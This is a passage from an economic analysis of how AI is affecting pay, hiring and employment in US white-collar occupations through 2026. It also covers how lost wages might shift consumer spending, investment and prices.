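| Sales representatives (non-technical, wholesale and manufacturing) | 0.63 | 0.70% | −0.5% | −1.3% |
| Database architects | 0.58 | 0.08% | +3.7% | −2.7% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.57 | 0.25% | +16.9% | −0.2% |
| Software testers | 0.52 | 0.05% | +1.7% | −2.9% |
| Statistical assistants | 0.51 | 0.02% | −12.1% | −5.4% |

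Over these two years, employment and real pay both rose for market research analysts, this report's running example of cheap AI's effect on pay. Real pay also rose for customer service representatives, who make up almost half the workers in the table. About 63 per cent of all workers in the table were in the four occupations where real pay rose.

Pay fell by a simple average of 0.9 per cent in the eleven occupations, but rose by 0.4 per cent across all 321. That 1.3-point gap is far smaller than the headline result. The rest of the headline result must come from the 2025 figures or from the comparison with average pay since 2015, which can also pick up trends that started before ChatGPT. The wage estimate also gives each occupation equal weight, so statistical assistants count as much as customer service representatives, even though there are about 85 times as many customer service representatives.

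The result depends heavily on the score at which Edlich and Slok count an occupation as highly exposed. A cutoff of 0.4 reduces the effect to 1.9 per cent, and a cutoff of 0.6 reduces it to 1.7 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from chance in so few occupations. Edlich and Slok interpret these results as a sign that stricter definitions pick out harder-hit workers, but the effect would then be largest at 0.6, where it is smallest.

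One possible explanation is that the calculation used the exposure score itself, which runs from 0 to 1, instead of a yes-or-no measure. They report an estimate for blue-collar jobs, which a yes-or-no measure could not produce because none of the eleven exposed occupations is blue-collar. If the calculation did use the score, 6.7 per cent would be the difference in pay between a hypothetical occupation in which people use Claude for every task and one in which they never use it. The pay gap between an occupation with a score of 0.6 and one with the average score of 0.17 would then be about 3 per cent, much closer to the estimates at the other cut-offs.

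### Why the Apollo result fits white-collar fears badly

Even if the headline figure is right, the pattern of losses does not fit the claim that AI is hurting well-paid professionals. Edlich and Slok find a fall of 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and no significant effect in the highest-paid quarter. For managers and professionals as a group, they find weak evidence of a fall of about 4 per cent.

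In Citrini Research's scenario, the slump starts when product managers and other high earners lose their salaries. Customer service and data entry are white-collar jobs in the broad sense, but people in these jobs don't have the large salaries, share portfolios and mortgages that make the scenario dangerous.

The study's largest effect, a fall of 24.3 per cent among service workers, is also its least reliable. Only one of the eleven occupations, medical transcription, is in that group, and real pay there fell by 1.5 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Edlich and Slok advise caution about the 24.3 per cent figure.

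Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* raises two further problems. First, the exposure scores come from a single AI company. BLS has since offered an official alternative in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). Second, data centre construction has increased demand for electricians and construction workers, whose jobs count as barely exposed. If their pay rises quickly, pay in exposed occupations will fall behind even if AI has had no direct effect on those occupations, though AI would still have caused the gap by raising other workers' pay.

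### A wage survey built for snapshots

The survey itself is another source of doubt, because the agencies that publish its figures have long warned against using them to track pay over time. The labour economist Guy Berger discussed AI exposure, wage growth and "the Proper Usage of OEWS" in a newsletter, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026).

*OEWS Wages*, a guide from California's employment agency (EDD), explains that each year's estimate pools three years of employer surveys. It adds that changes in survey methods, data collection and occupation codes make years harder to compare. BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions* also warned that pooling limits the survey's usefulness for analysing trends.

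BLS combined six half-yearly survey rounds, going back to November 2012, to produce its May 2015 figures. If it kept the same schedule, only one of the six rounds behind the May 2023 figures came after ChatGPT's release, compared with three for May 2024 and five for May 2025.

BLS also updated the older wage reports using the pay growth of a broader category of workers. If programmers' pay stayed flat while pay for professionals in general rose by 4 per cent, the update would add 4 per cent to a programmer's wage reported a year earlier, which would partly hide how far programmers had fallen behind. Pooling therefore tends to make a real fall in pay appear later and smaller in the data, so it doesn't explain why a study would find a fall that never happened.

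Changes in codes and methods are more likely to do that. If an occupation's definition changes to include more junior staff, its average pay can drop in a single year even if nobody earns less. Such errors would largely cancel out across hundreds of exposed occupations, but two or three of them could shift an average of eleven occupations.

### What employers offer new recruits

The strongest evidence that pay is falling comes from Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, who also found that workers exposed to AI had become less likely to change jobs. Their data on knowledge-intensive industries came from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), with old occupation codes converted to new ones, and from Revelio, a database built from online CVs, professional profiles and job advertisements.

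Azar and colleagues examined how pay varied with exposure across occupations, rather than dividing occupations into exposed and unexposed groups. They measured exposure by the tasks that language models could do or speed up. The table shows the estimated pay gap between occupations at the 90th and 10th percentiles of exposure, relative to the gap in 2022.

| Measure of pay | Latest year | Change |
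|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay of all staff (OEWS) | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay in job advertisements (Revelio) | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay in new jobs (Revelio) | 2026 | −10.8% |
| Junior positions only (Revelio) | 2026 | −7.5% |
| Mid-level positions only (Revelio) | 2026 | −3.2% |
| Senior positions only (Revelio) | 2026 | No significant change |

Like Edlich and Slok, they found no significant change in employment across all ages. The losses in junior positions extended to people over 40, so job level mattered more than age.

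The Revelio analysis is stricter than Apollo's. It compares jobs with different exposure inside the same firm in the same year, and controls for local labour market conditions and how easily people can work from home in each occupation, since remote work might have changed pay after the pandemic. Azar and colleagues report that their results hold under these controls and several more demanding ones, and that changes in workers' average education, experience or demographics don't explain them.

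Revelio's figures for starting wages are partly estimates, based on job title, firm and place. The company draws on job advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and survey data. If the estimates are wrong for new kinds of job, the error could look like an effect of AI. Advertised wages are a useful check because they come directly from employers, and they show a slightly smaller fall. However, not all employers advertise pay, and those that do may differ from the rest.

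In the OEWS data, the gap narrowed from 6.7 per cent in 2024 to 4.9 per cent in 2025, even though AI was getting better and more people were using it. Part of the 2024 gap may be noise or the effect of something other than AI. All these figures are relative, so they are compatible with a small pay rise in exposed jobs and a larger one elsewhere.

### Studies that find no fall in pay

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, however, found no relationship between AI exposure and pay growth since autumn 2022 across 205 occupations. Average weekly pay, not adjusted for inflation, rose by 7.5 per cent nationwide and by 8.5 per cent in the most exposed tenth of industries. In computer systems design it rose by 16.7 per cent, even though employment there lagged behind the rest of the economy.

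Averages like these can rise while pay for new recruits falls. Suppose an agency employs five junior analysts at $60,000 each and five senior ones at $120,000, so average pay is $90,000. It then lets two junior posts lapse and pays the other three juniors $54,000. The average rises to $95,250, although no one has had a raise and junior pay has fallen by 10%. The Dallas Fed's figures are good evidence against a broad fall in pay, but they don't rule out lower pay for beginners.

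In the table of eleven occupations, customer service and data entry both lost jobs while their average pay rose, and the reason is again unclear. Employers may have valued the remaining staff more, as happened with accounting clerks after 1980, or they may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard found AI had minimal effects on entry-level earnings or hours worked in Denmark. They suggest that differences in labour-market institutions, measures of AI use or statistical methods might explain the contrast with the United States. If Danish employers had needed less junior work but could not easily reduce pay, hours should have dropped, but they barely did.

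Studies that compare pay levels at one point in time don't show whether AI changed pay. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, find that workers exposed to AI earn slightly more than others, but well-paid, highly educated people were already more likely to have tasks suited to AI.

### Unemployment, graduates and missing jobs

In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reviewed 18 months of the company's research on jobs and concluded that AI had not significantly affected the US labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June, and there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people. Unemployment had not risen more among people whose work Claude often automates than among others. McCrory did not expect AI to raise it noticeably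 within the following year.

McCrory works for a company with an interest in calming fears about its products, but he was contradicting its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. One reason McCrory gives for his view is that there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs people to direct it and catch mistakes.

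His comparison of unemployment by occupation can't settle what happened to pay, because a programmer who accepts a lower salary is still employed. It also can't settle what happened to beginners, who ADP's records suggest are losing out, because it can miss graduates who have never worked and so have no previous occupation.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

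Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the household survey covers only 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages each month, while ADP's records cover at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25 alone. A survey that small would probably detect a surge in graduate unemployment but could miss a modest rise. The two studies can also both be right if graduates who can't get programming jobs find other work. Their unemployment then stays low, but they may earn less than they would have as programmers.

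The data show slow hiring more clearly than unemployment. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. The report defines white-collar work narrowly, counting about 31.9 million jobs rather than the 100 million in the broad BLS categories. That number had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. If white-collar employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019, there would have been 1.5 million more of these jobs.

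The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the shortfall of 1.5 million is an estimate based on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertised jobs open to beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it was almost unchanged. This fits the ADP result, though the figures cover only job advertisements.

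Occupation-wide figures show less damage. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) combines records of how people use Microsoft's Copilot with official data on jobs and wages. It reports that occupations in which AI is most useful gained jobs overall from 2019 to 2024. ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022, so more than half of that period is little help in judging its effects.

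### The national figures in late 2026

The wider labour market was improving. In September, Berger reported that new claims for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 for a second week running, which means layoffs were very low. Job advertisements on the website Indeed had stopped falling year on year after almost four years. In November the unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent, lower than when McCrory wrote.

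Pay was weaker, with average real pay falling about 0.7 per cent in the year to November. This average combines office workers with others, and inflation affected everyone, so AI did not necessarily cause a fall in an office worker's real pay in 2026.

The labour share of US nonfarm business output reportedly stood at 52.8 per cent in mid-2026, which would be a record low. That fits the argument that income is moving from workers to owners, but it is weak evidence that AI is responsible. The share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, and it falls whenever output per hour grows faster than real hourly pay. In 2026 inflation was eroding real pay, while productivity was growing strongly for reasons that Federal Reserve economists thought predated generative AI. The labour share would therefore probably have fallen that year even if no firm had replaced workers with AI.

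### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Most studies that link AI exposure to employment can't separate the effects of AI from those of several other changes that happened at about the same time, according to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*.

Higher interest rates are the most obvious alternative explanation. They hit firms that depend on borrowing or investors to grow, including many software companies, which employ many people in jobs exposed to AI. Comparing workers within one firm doesn't remove this effect if a firm short of money cancels new software projects but keeps its sales staff.

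Over-hiring after the pandemic would produce a similar pattern. Technology companies and other employers hired large numbers of office staff in 2021 and 2022, and some later found they had too many. The easiest way to shrink without layoffs is to stop recruiting, which mainly affects people starting their careers. Youth employment in jobs exposed to AI would then fall even at companies that had never bought any AI.

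Remote work is a third possible explanation. Fairlie and Wu find some evidence that unemployment in summer 2026 was linked to how easily people could do an occupation from home. Employers might be moving remote jobs abroad or avoiding hiring beginners they would have to train over video calls. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they left out jobs suited to remote work, so remote work can't fully explain the gap in their data.

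The timing fits these rival explanations better at first and AI better later. The divergence among young workers was already visible in late 2022 and early 2023, and the fall in white-collar jobs began in April 2023. Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems could solve only 4.4 per cent of the problems on a well-known programming test in 2023. Firms probably had not yet replaced many junior programmers with models that weak, though some may have paused hiring because they expected better ones.

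By mid-2026, AI models were far more capable and the slump in job advertisements was ending. Yet the gap for young workers widened from 15 to 19 per cent. If over-hiring alone had caused the gap, it should have begun to close as firms reduced their surplus staff. AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the recent widening than of the original gap.

Berger expects the business cycle to remain the main influence on total unemployment, but in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* he also expects AI to bring lower wages and costly job changes for many of the workers it affects. The national labour market can therefore be healthy while particular occupations suffer large losses.

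### Pay, as distinct from jobs

The studies differ most clearly on whether firms adjust through jobs or pay. ADP's records show fewer young people in exposed jobs and almost no change in salaries, while Azar and colleagues find lower pay and no overall change in employment.

Their employment results are compatible because workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of most occupations, so even a large fall in their numbers may barely change the total. ADP's figures for all ages show no strong link between AI exposure and job losses either.

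Their pay results can be partly reconciled too, because employers who want to lower pay usually start with new recruits. The figures from Azar and colleagues imply that about 16 per cent of workers left their jobs each year before ChatGPT. At that rate, a firm replaces about 41 per cent of its staff in three years. If all the replacements earned 10.8 per cent less than their predecessors, average pay would fall by about 4.4 per cent, close to the 4.9 per cent fall in the OEWS data. Lower starting pay could explain nearly all of that fall, even if nobody who stayed in their job took a pay cut. The calculation is rough, since the gap in starting pay probably opened gradually and people who stay longer may catch up.

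The Revelio and ADP pay data still conflict. Most people aged 22 to 25 have started their jobs recently, so if starting pay had fallen by a tenth in exposed occupations, their salaries in ADP's records should have fallen too. Some of the difference may be due to dates, because the published ADP salary results end in September 2025 and the Revelio data run to June 2026. Firms may also have cut their lowest-paid junior jobs, which would raise the average salary of the young people who remained. Or Revelio's estimates may overstate the fall in pay.

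Together, the studies suggest that pay for junior staff and new recruits in AI-exposed US occupations has fallen in relative terms, probably by several per cent since 2022. There is considerable doubt about how much of this fall AI caused. None of the studies finds a clear fall in pay for senior professionals. The losses so far are therefore much smaller than in the scenarios of a spending collapse, and they mostly affect people with less to spend.

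ADP could help resolve the conflict by comparing starting salaries for the same job title at the same firm before and after 2022. Its payroll records contain what employers paid, so the comparison would not depend on Revelio's estimates or the pooled government survey. It would also distinguish a fall in pay for new hires from a change in whom firms hire.

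## Whether someone else spends what workers lose

The pay losses found so far are too small to cause a slump. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Edlich and Slok's estimate that 5.8 million exposed workers are missing out on about $28 billion of wage growth a year, or roughly 0.1 per cent of US output. A much larger loss would be dangerous if the money went to people who spend little of it. Evidence on household spending gives a rough idea of how much spending would be lost.

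### How much people cut back when they lose pay

In *The Matching Multiplier and the Amplification of Recessions*, Patterson (2019) used a long-running US household survey to compare people who lost their jobs with people who kept them. Household spending fell by about 50 cents for each dollar of earnings lost. Young, Black and low-paid workers cut back more than others, probably because they had less saved.

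*The most exposed workers in the coronavirus recession are also key consumers* (Patterson, 2020) splits workers by whether people in their occupation could easily work from home. Engineers, managers and others who could, in industries the pandemic hit less directly, cut spending about half as much for each dollar of income they lost as on-site workers in the industries it hit first. Many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI.

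Ordinary recessions mostly hurt the people who cut their spending most when they lose income, because firms lay off receptionists before scientists. Patterson finds in the 2023 version of the earlier paper that this pattern raises the economy's marginal propensity to consume by 20 per cent. A slump that began with well-paid professionals would not be amplified in this way. But the losses so far mostly affect junior staff, who cut spending more for each dollar they lose.

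A lasting pay cut may reduce spending differently from a spell of unemployment. Straub (2019), in *Consumption, Savings, and the Distribution of Permanent Income*, estimates that a household with 1 per cent more lasting income consumes about 0.7 per cent more. This implies that a household that spends 80 per cent of its income would cut spending by 56 cents for each dollar of income it permanently loses. For a richer household that spends 60 per cent, the figure is 42 cents. Fifty cents is therefore a reasonable guess for office workers.

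People might also cut spending more for each dollar they lose as a slump deepens. *Marginal Propensity to Consume in Recessions* (Sokolova, 2022) analysed 1,244 estimates and found that people spend 4 to 5 cents more of each extra dollar they receive for every percentage point that unemployment rises. But those estimates concern stimulus cheques and other small payments, and Patterson found that the spending response to lost earnings hardly varied with local unemployment.

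### Does the top tenth do half the spending?

Chen argues that AI could hit consumption unusually hard because high earners do much of the spending and hold many of the exposed jobs. Chen puts the top fifth's share of US consumer spending at 47 to 65 per cent. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, has a better-known estimate of 49.2 per cent for the top tenth, which Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* reported in September 2025.

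Moody's has since lowered its estimate, and other measures are about half as high. The table uses figures from Advisor Perspectives (2026) and Horwich's *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (2026).

| Measure | Top tenth's share of spending | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, original | 49.2% (mid-2025) | Income minus estimated saving |
| Moody's, revised | 45.8% (2025) | The same, with an adjustment for taxes |
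| Government prototype | 25.7% (2023) | Survey answers scaled up to match national accounts |
| BLS household survey | 22.9% (2024) | Households report what they spent |

Moody's estimates each income group's spending indirectly. It uses data on wealth and financial flows to estimate how much the group saves, then subtracts that from the group's disposable income. The economist Antoine Levy objects that the top tenth receive only about 30 to 37 per cent of income after taxes and benefits. They save a larger share of it than other people do, so their share of spending should be lower still. The objection is strong, although rich people can borrow against their assets to spend more than their income.

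The survey has the opposite problem, because it captures less than 60 per cent of the consumer spending in the national accounts and the richest households are the least willing to answer questions about money. Zandi is more confident that the top tenth's share has risen than he is in the 45 per cent figure. Even the rise is uncertain, because the government prototype shows the share slightly lower in 2023 than in 2000, when it was 26.3 per cent. Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026) cites a Pantheon Macroeconomics estimate that the wealthiest households' share has stayed at about 40 per cent for 25 years.

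The top tenth's true share of spending probably lies between the survey's figure and Moody's. But that share measures how much rich households buy, not how much they would cut if they lost income. In an invented example, a manager loses $50,000 of pay and cuts spending by 30 cents for each dollar lost, while a receptionist loses $20,000 and cuts spending by 70 cents per dollar. The manager spends $15,000 less and the receptionist $14,000 less. Shops therefore lose slightly more sales from the manager's pay loss, but less than half as much per dollar of lost pay.

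Chen claims that falling white-collar pay would reduce consumption by far more than its direct effect on the labour share. Concentrated spending can't cause this by itself, because people rarely cut their spending by more than they lose. Something else would have to contribute, such as frightened colleagues saving more or borrowers defaulting.

Hoham and Yang, in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, simulated both kinds of shock for the Dallas Fed. A rise in unemployment from 4 to 6 per cent reduced consumption only slightly, partly because of unemployment benefits. A year with no return on assets reduced it much more. Greater concentration of spending made the economy a little less sensitive to job losses and a little more sensitive to falling asset prices. They modelled a mild, temporary downturn, so their result is weaker evidence that consumption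 would hold up after a permanent loss of pay.

### What owners and customers do with the money

If lost pay becomes profit, it reaches owners as dividends or higher share prices. *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending* (Beach, Gamber and Moran, 2025) estimates that the top fifth of earners spend an extra 0.8 cents a year for each dollar their wealth rises, compared with 7.5 cents for everyone else. The top fifth own 87 per cent of shares and mutual funds, according to Lichtenberg. The Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* uses a standard estimate of about 2 cents for share wealth in general.

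These small amounts are per dollar of wealth, and a lasting increase in profit raises wealth by many times one year's profit. If investors value shares at an assumed 20 times yearly profit, each extra dollar of yearly profit adds $20 of wealth. At 0.8 to 2 cents per dollar of wealth, owners then spend an extra 16 to 40 cents a year, which is close to the range Chen discusses. A higher multiple would raise this range.

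Owners can also spend more before workers lose anything, because share prices respond to expected profits. Lichtenberg reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that US household wealth rose by about $21 trillion between early 2024 and early 2026, half of it from directly held shares. If households spend 0.8 to 2 cents more per year for each dollar gained, the gain from shares would add roughly $85–210 billion to yearly spending, several times the $28 billion in lost wage growth. However, AI explains only part of the rise in share prices.

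Morgan Stanley also calculates that a household in the top fifth needs its portfolio to rise by 4 per cent to offset a 1 per cent loss of pay. These households own shares worth six times their yearly pay on average, so a 4 per cent rise adds $24 of wealth for each dollar of lost pay. That would keep their spending steady if they spent an extra 2 cents for each dollar of added wealth and cut spending by 50 cents for each dollar of lost pay. If they spent only 0.8 cents of each dollar of added wealth, the portfolio would have to rise by about 10 per cent.

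An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Households headed by someone over 55 own 79 per cent of the shares, so a 25-year-old who can't get an analyst's job is unlikely to have a portfolio that makes up for the lost wages.

Lower prices reach more people. Beach and colleagues estimate that Americans spend about 65 cents of each extra dollar of income, excluding government benefits. If cheaper services leave ordinary households with extra money, those households will probably spend a similar share of it.

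### Working through a loss of $100 billion

Suppose office workers lose $100 billion of pay a year, about 3.5 times Edlich and Slok's estimate, and spend $50 billion less. The table uses the figures above to show how the first-round effect on consumption depends on who receives the money they lose.

| Who receives the $100 billion | Their extra consumption | Net change in consumption |
|---|---|---|
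| Owners, who spend 0.8 cents per dollar of wealth | $16 billion | −$34 billion |
| Owners, who spend 2 cents per dollar of wealth | $40 billion | −$10 billion |
| Households, through lower prices | $65 billion | +$15 billion |
| Half to owners, a quarter to households, a quarter to AI suppliers | $30 billion | −$20 billion |

The gain in the third row depends on ordinary customers spending more of each dollar than office workers do. If both groups spent 50 cents of each dollar, consumption would not change. The last row uses the midpoint for owners and assumes that AI suppliers' revenue leads to no consumption. If the suppliers spent two-thirds of their $25 billion on American electricity, buildings and staff, that spending would replace about $17 billion of the missing $20 billion.

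In the worst of these cases, someone else would have to spend or invest another $34 billion a year, about 0.1 per cent of US output, for as long as the pay loss lasted. Otherwise, each dollar of lost sales would lead to another 50 cents of spending cuts, eventually doubling the fall in spending.

### Whether AI investment fills the gap

AI investment in 2026 was far larger than this gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year, according to figures Fortune published in October. Tom's Hardware puts their 2025 total at about $410 billion. The relevant figure is the $330 billion increase, because the 2025 spending was already supporting the economy.

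Some of that money supports jobs abroad. The Economic Policy Institute guesses that a third or more of the computer equipment in the AI buildout is imported. American suppliers would receive $220 billion if imports make up a third of the whole increase, and $110 billion if they make up two-thirds. These are upper estimates because the four companies also build data centres in other countries and not all of their investment is for AI.

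Even $110 billion is three times the worst-case gap. By this arithmetic, the increase in investment could make up for about $320 billion to $650 billion of lost pay, or 1 to 2 per cent of US output, even if owners spent very little of their gains. The Federal Reserve was trying to curb inflation in late 2026, so a modest fall in white-collar spending would have helped it.

In Citrini Research's scenario, by contrast, the labour share falls by ten percentage points, or roughly $3 trillion a year. If all of that went to owners, consumption would drop by about $300 billion to $1 trillion. Even the smaller drop, which assumes owners spend more of the money, is more than the increase in AI investment could replace. The outcome would then depend on much larger price cuts, lower interest rates or government help.

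Companies also have to keep their investment at the higher level to fill a constant gap, because a data centre adds to spending while a company builds it, but the analyst loses the pay every year. They don't need to increase investment by another $330 billion each year.

### What happened as the rich saved more

Total spending didn't collapse during the long fall in the US labour share. *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) finds that the top 1 per cent saved more each year after 2000 than in the 1960s and 1970s, by an amount equal to 3 per cent of national income.

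Net investment fell relative to national income, when it should have risen if saving automatically financed new factories and offices. The savings of the rich financed borrowing by other households and the government, often indirectly through banks, funds and company shares. Claims on this debt made up almost two-thirds of the increase in the top 1 per cent's accumulation of financial assets.

In a later version that uses tax records from 1963 to 2019, Mian and colleagues find that these savings financed much of the growth in middle-class borrowing before 2008 and in federal debt afterwards. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Understanding the macroeconomic consequences of rising income and wealth inequality* concludes that once households can't or won't borrow more, the government has to run deficits to keep demand up.

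Interest rates fell over the same period. In Mian, Straub and Sufi's *What Explains the Decline in r\*?*, rising inequality explains the fall in the natural interest rate better than the ageing of baby boomers. In Straub's model, rising inequality in long-term pay lowers the rate by about one percentage point, roughly a third of the total decline since the 1980s. A critique from the Institute for New Economic Thinking rejects this explanation and puts much of the blame for inequality, high debts and slow growth on central bankers and governments.

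The history supports the optimists' claim that a lot of income can shift towards people who save more without causing a permanent slump. It gives much less support to the version of Say's law in which saving turns smoothly into investment. Demand held up partly because other people went into debt, and that borrowing ended in the 2008 financial crisis. Beach and colleagues find that from 2012 to 2019 consumption ran about 4.5 per cent below what income and wealth would normally predict, and that the concentration of wealth explains most of the shortfall.

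The comparison with AI is imperfect. Much of the rise in inequality came from a widening gap between high and low pay rather than a shift of income from workers to owners. The rise also took decades, which gave interest rates time to fall and lenders time to find borrowers. But AI companies were investing heavily in 2026, whereas investment had been weak during the earlier rise in saving.

### Whether lower costs reach customers

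Lower prices are the best replacement for lost pay in the worked example, but they depend on competition. In a standard model, N equal firms face a straight-line demand curve and each chooses how much to produce. If costs fall for all of them,

share of the cost cut that reaches the price = N / (N + 1)

Seven competing agencies would pass on seven-eighths of a saving, while a monopolist would pass on only half. Companies buy most market reports, so consumers gain only if those companies lower their own prices too. If an agency and its client each pass on half, consumers receive a quarter of the saving.

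In the $100 billion example, consumption would fall unless households received between 40 and 70 per cent of the money as lower prices, with owners getting the rest. Competitive industries could pass on that much, but a monopolist selling to another monopolist could not.

Profit margins in 2026 suggest that firms were keeping much of their gains. According to Lichtenberg, Michael Gapen of Morgan Stanley found that the profits of non-financial companies reached 15.2 per cent of their value added in the second quarter, near the highest level since the Second World War. Prices per unit of output rose by 2.3 cents while costs barely moved, so nearly all of the increase became profit. Gapen doubted that this could last.

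These figures are weak evidence about AI because they cover companies that barely use it, and Gapen attributes the jump to pricing power rather than AI-driven productivity gains. The Economic Policy Institute also reports that the profit share in this sector fell by about two percentage points over 2024 and 2025, shortly before the jump, as AI use was spreading. A better test would compare prices in industries where AI has cut costs sharply, such as customer support, with prices for similar services where it hasn't.

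### Who kept spending in 2026

Consumer spending held up for most of 2026 although average real pay was falling. Bramwell (2026), in *U.S. Consumers Press Pause After Strong Spending Last Quarter*, reports that spending stalled in October after surging earlier in the year. The pause may have begun in September, when spending rose by 0.5 per cent but was almost flat after inflation, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Spending More Money. But They're Not Actually Buying Much More* (2026). Two months of data are too few to establish a trend.

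Households earning more than $125,000 have driven the growth in retail spending since 2023, according to the New York Fed (2026). Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports that spending on American Express cards, whose holders tend to be affluent, rose by 8 per cent in the year to the third quarter, while poorer shoppers looked for bargains at discount stores. It quotes the economist Dean Baker as saying that "wages are not driving consumption".

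This fits the optimists' claim that others can spend when workers can't. But in *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*, Pringle (2026) reports Zandi's warning that spending by well-off households depends on high share prices, which may not last.

The Economic Policy Institute estimates that if share valuations fell by a quarter, to slightly above their long-run average, households would lose about $10 trillion and spend $200 billion less, or 0.65 per cent of US output. That probably wouldn't cause a recession in a healthy economy. But AI investment could fall at the same time, because companies that fall behind their competitors may stop investing. Owners' spending and AI investment both depend on expected AI profits, so the two main replacements for lost pay in 2026 could disappear together.

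The effect of a fall in AI share prices would depend heavily on its cause. If AI turned out to be less capable than investors had hoped, firms would also replace fewer workers. If it worked well but competition kept suppliers' profits low, customers would gain from low prices while investment and share wealth fell. The danger to demand would be greatest if companies stopped building within a few months but price cuts took several years to reach households.

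## How quickly workers and firms adjust, compared with AI progress

In 2026, AI models got better at office work much faster than employers adopted them. The slow adoption gives workers some time to adjust, but after earlier shocks many workers needed a decade or more to recover, and some never did.

### Models and employers in 2026

OpenAI estimates that its agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the share they finished without help rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. The figures would overstate the models' improvement if researchers learned to delegate only what agents do well, and understate it if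 they began delegating harder work.

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. On the original trend, that length doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. The essay *metr time horizons now 10x year* reports that it doubled about every three and a half months among models from 2024 and 2025, or roughly tenfold a year, but warns that METR's choice of tasks may explain some of the speed. Both measures come from software and AI research, where success is easier to check than in most office work.

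Employers moved more slowly. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* compiles the answers. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports a separate survey of workers. The table compares both with OpenAI's figures.

| Measure | Start | End | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI's agents finish unaided | 23% | 46% | March to October 2026 |
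| Four-to-eight-hour tasks they finish unaided | 13% | 35% | March to October 2026 |
| US businesses using AI in any function | 19.1% | 24.6% | Late March to early October 2026 |
| US workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | Mid-2024 to mid-2026 |
| Share of work hours in which AI helped | 4.1% | 6.3% | About the same |
| Share of work hours that AI saved | 1.6% | 2.2% | About the same |

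While the agents' success rate doubled, the number of businesses using AI grew by less than a third. The rows don't show how many times faster AI is improving than businesses are adopting it, because one is a success rate in one laboratory and the other is a share of all businesses.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of firms paid for AI in September, but this figure apparently comes from Ramp's records of its own customers, who are probably keener on new software than most firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69 per cent of firms use it. The Census figure for last winter, reported in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), is only 18 per cent, partly because it counts small and large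 firms equally. The firms that used AI employed 32 per cent of workers.

The Census Bureau has also changed its question about AI use twice. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that measured use jumped from about 10 to 18 per cent in November 2025, when the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, not only in producing goods or services. Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that since October 2026 the question has asked about "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. The share was 25.0 per cent at the start of November 2026, so the second change seems not to have distorted the figures much.

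AI use is more common in office-based industries than in others. In early May, 39.7 per cent of businesses in the information sector and 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14 per cent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

But pay and jobs depend more on how heavily people use AI than on how many use it. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over three years. When the Census Bureau asked businesses last winter about the previous six months, 95.7 per cent reported no effect on employment, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

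### Why firms lag behind the models

Some of the delay comes from the harm mistakes can do and from rules about private data. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) compares AI use in each occupation with the rate predicted by exposure scores. The predicted rate for medical secretaries is 61 per cent, but only 17 per cent use AI.
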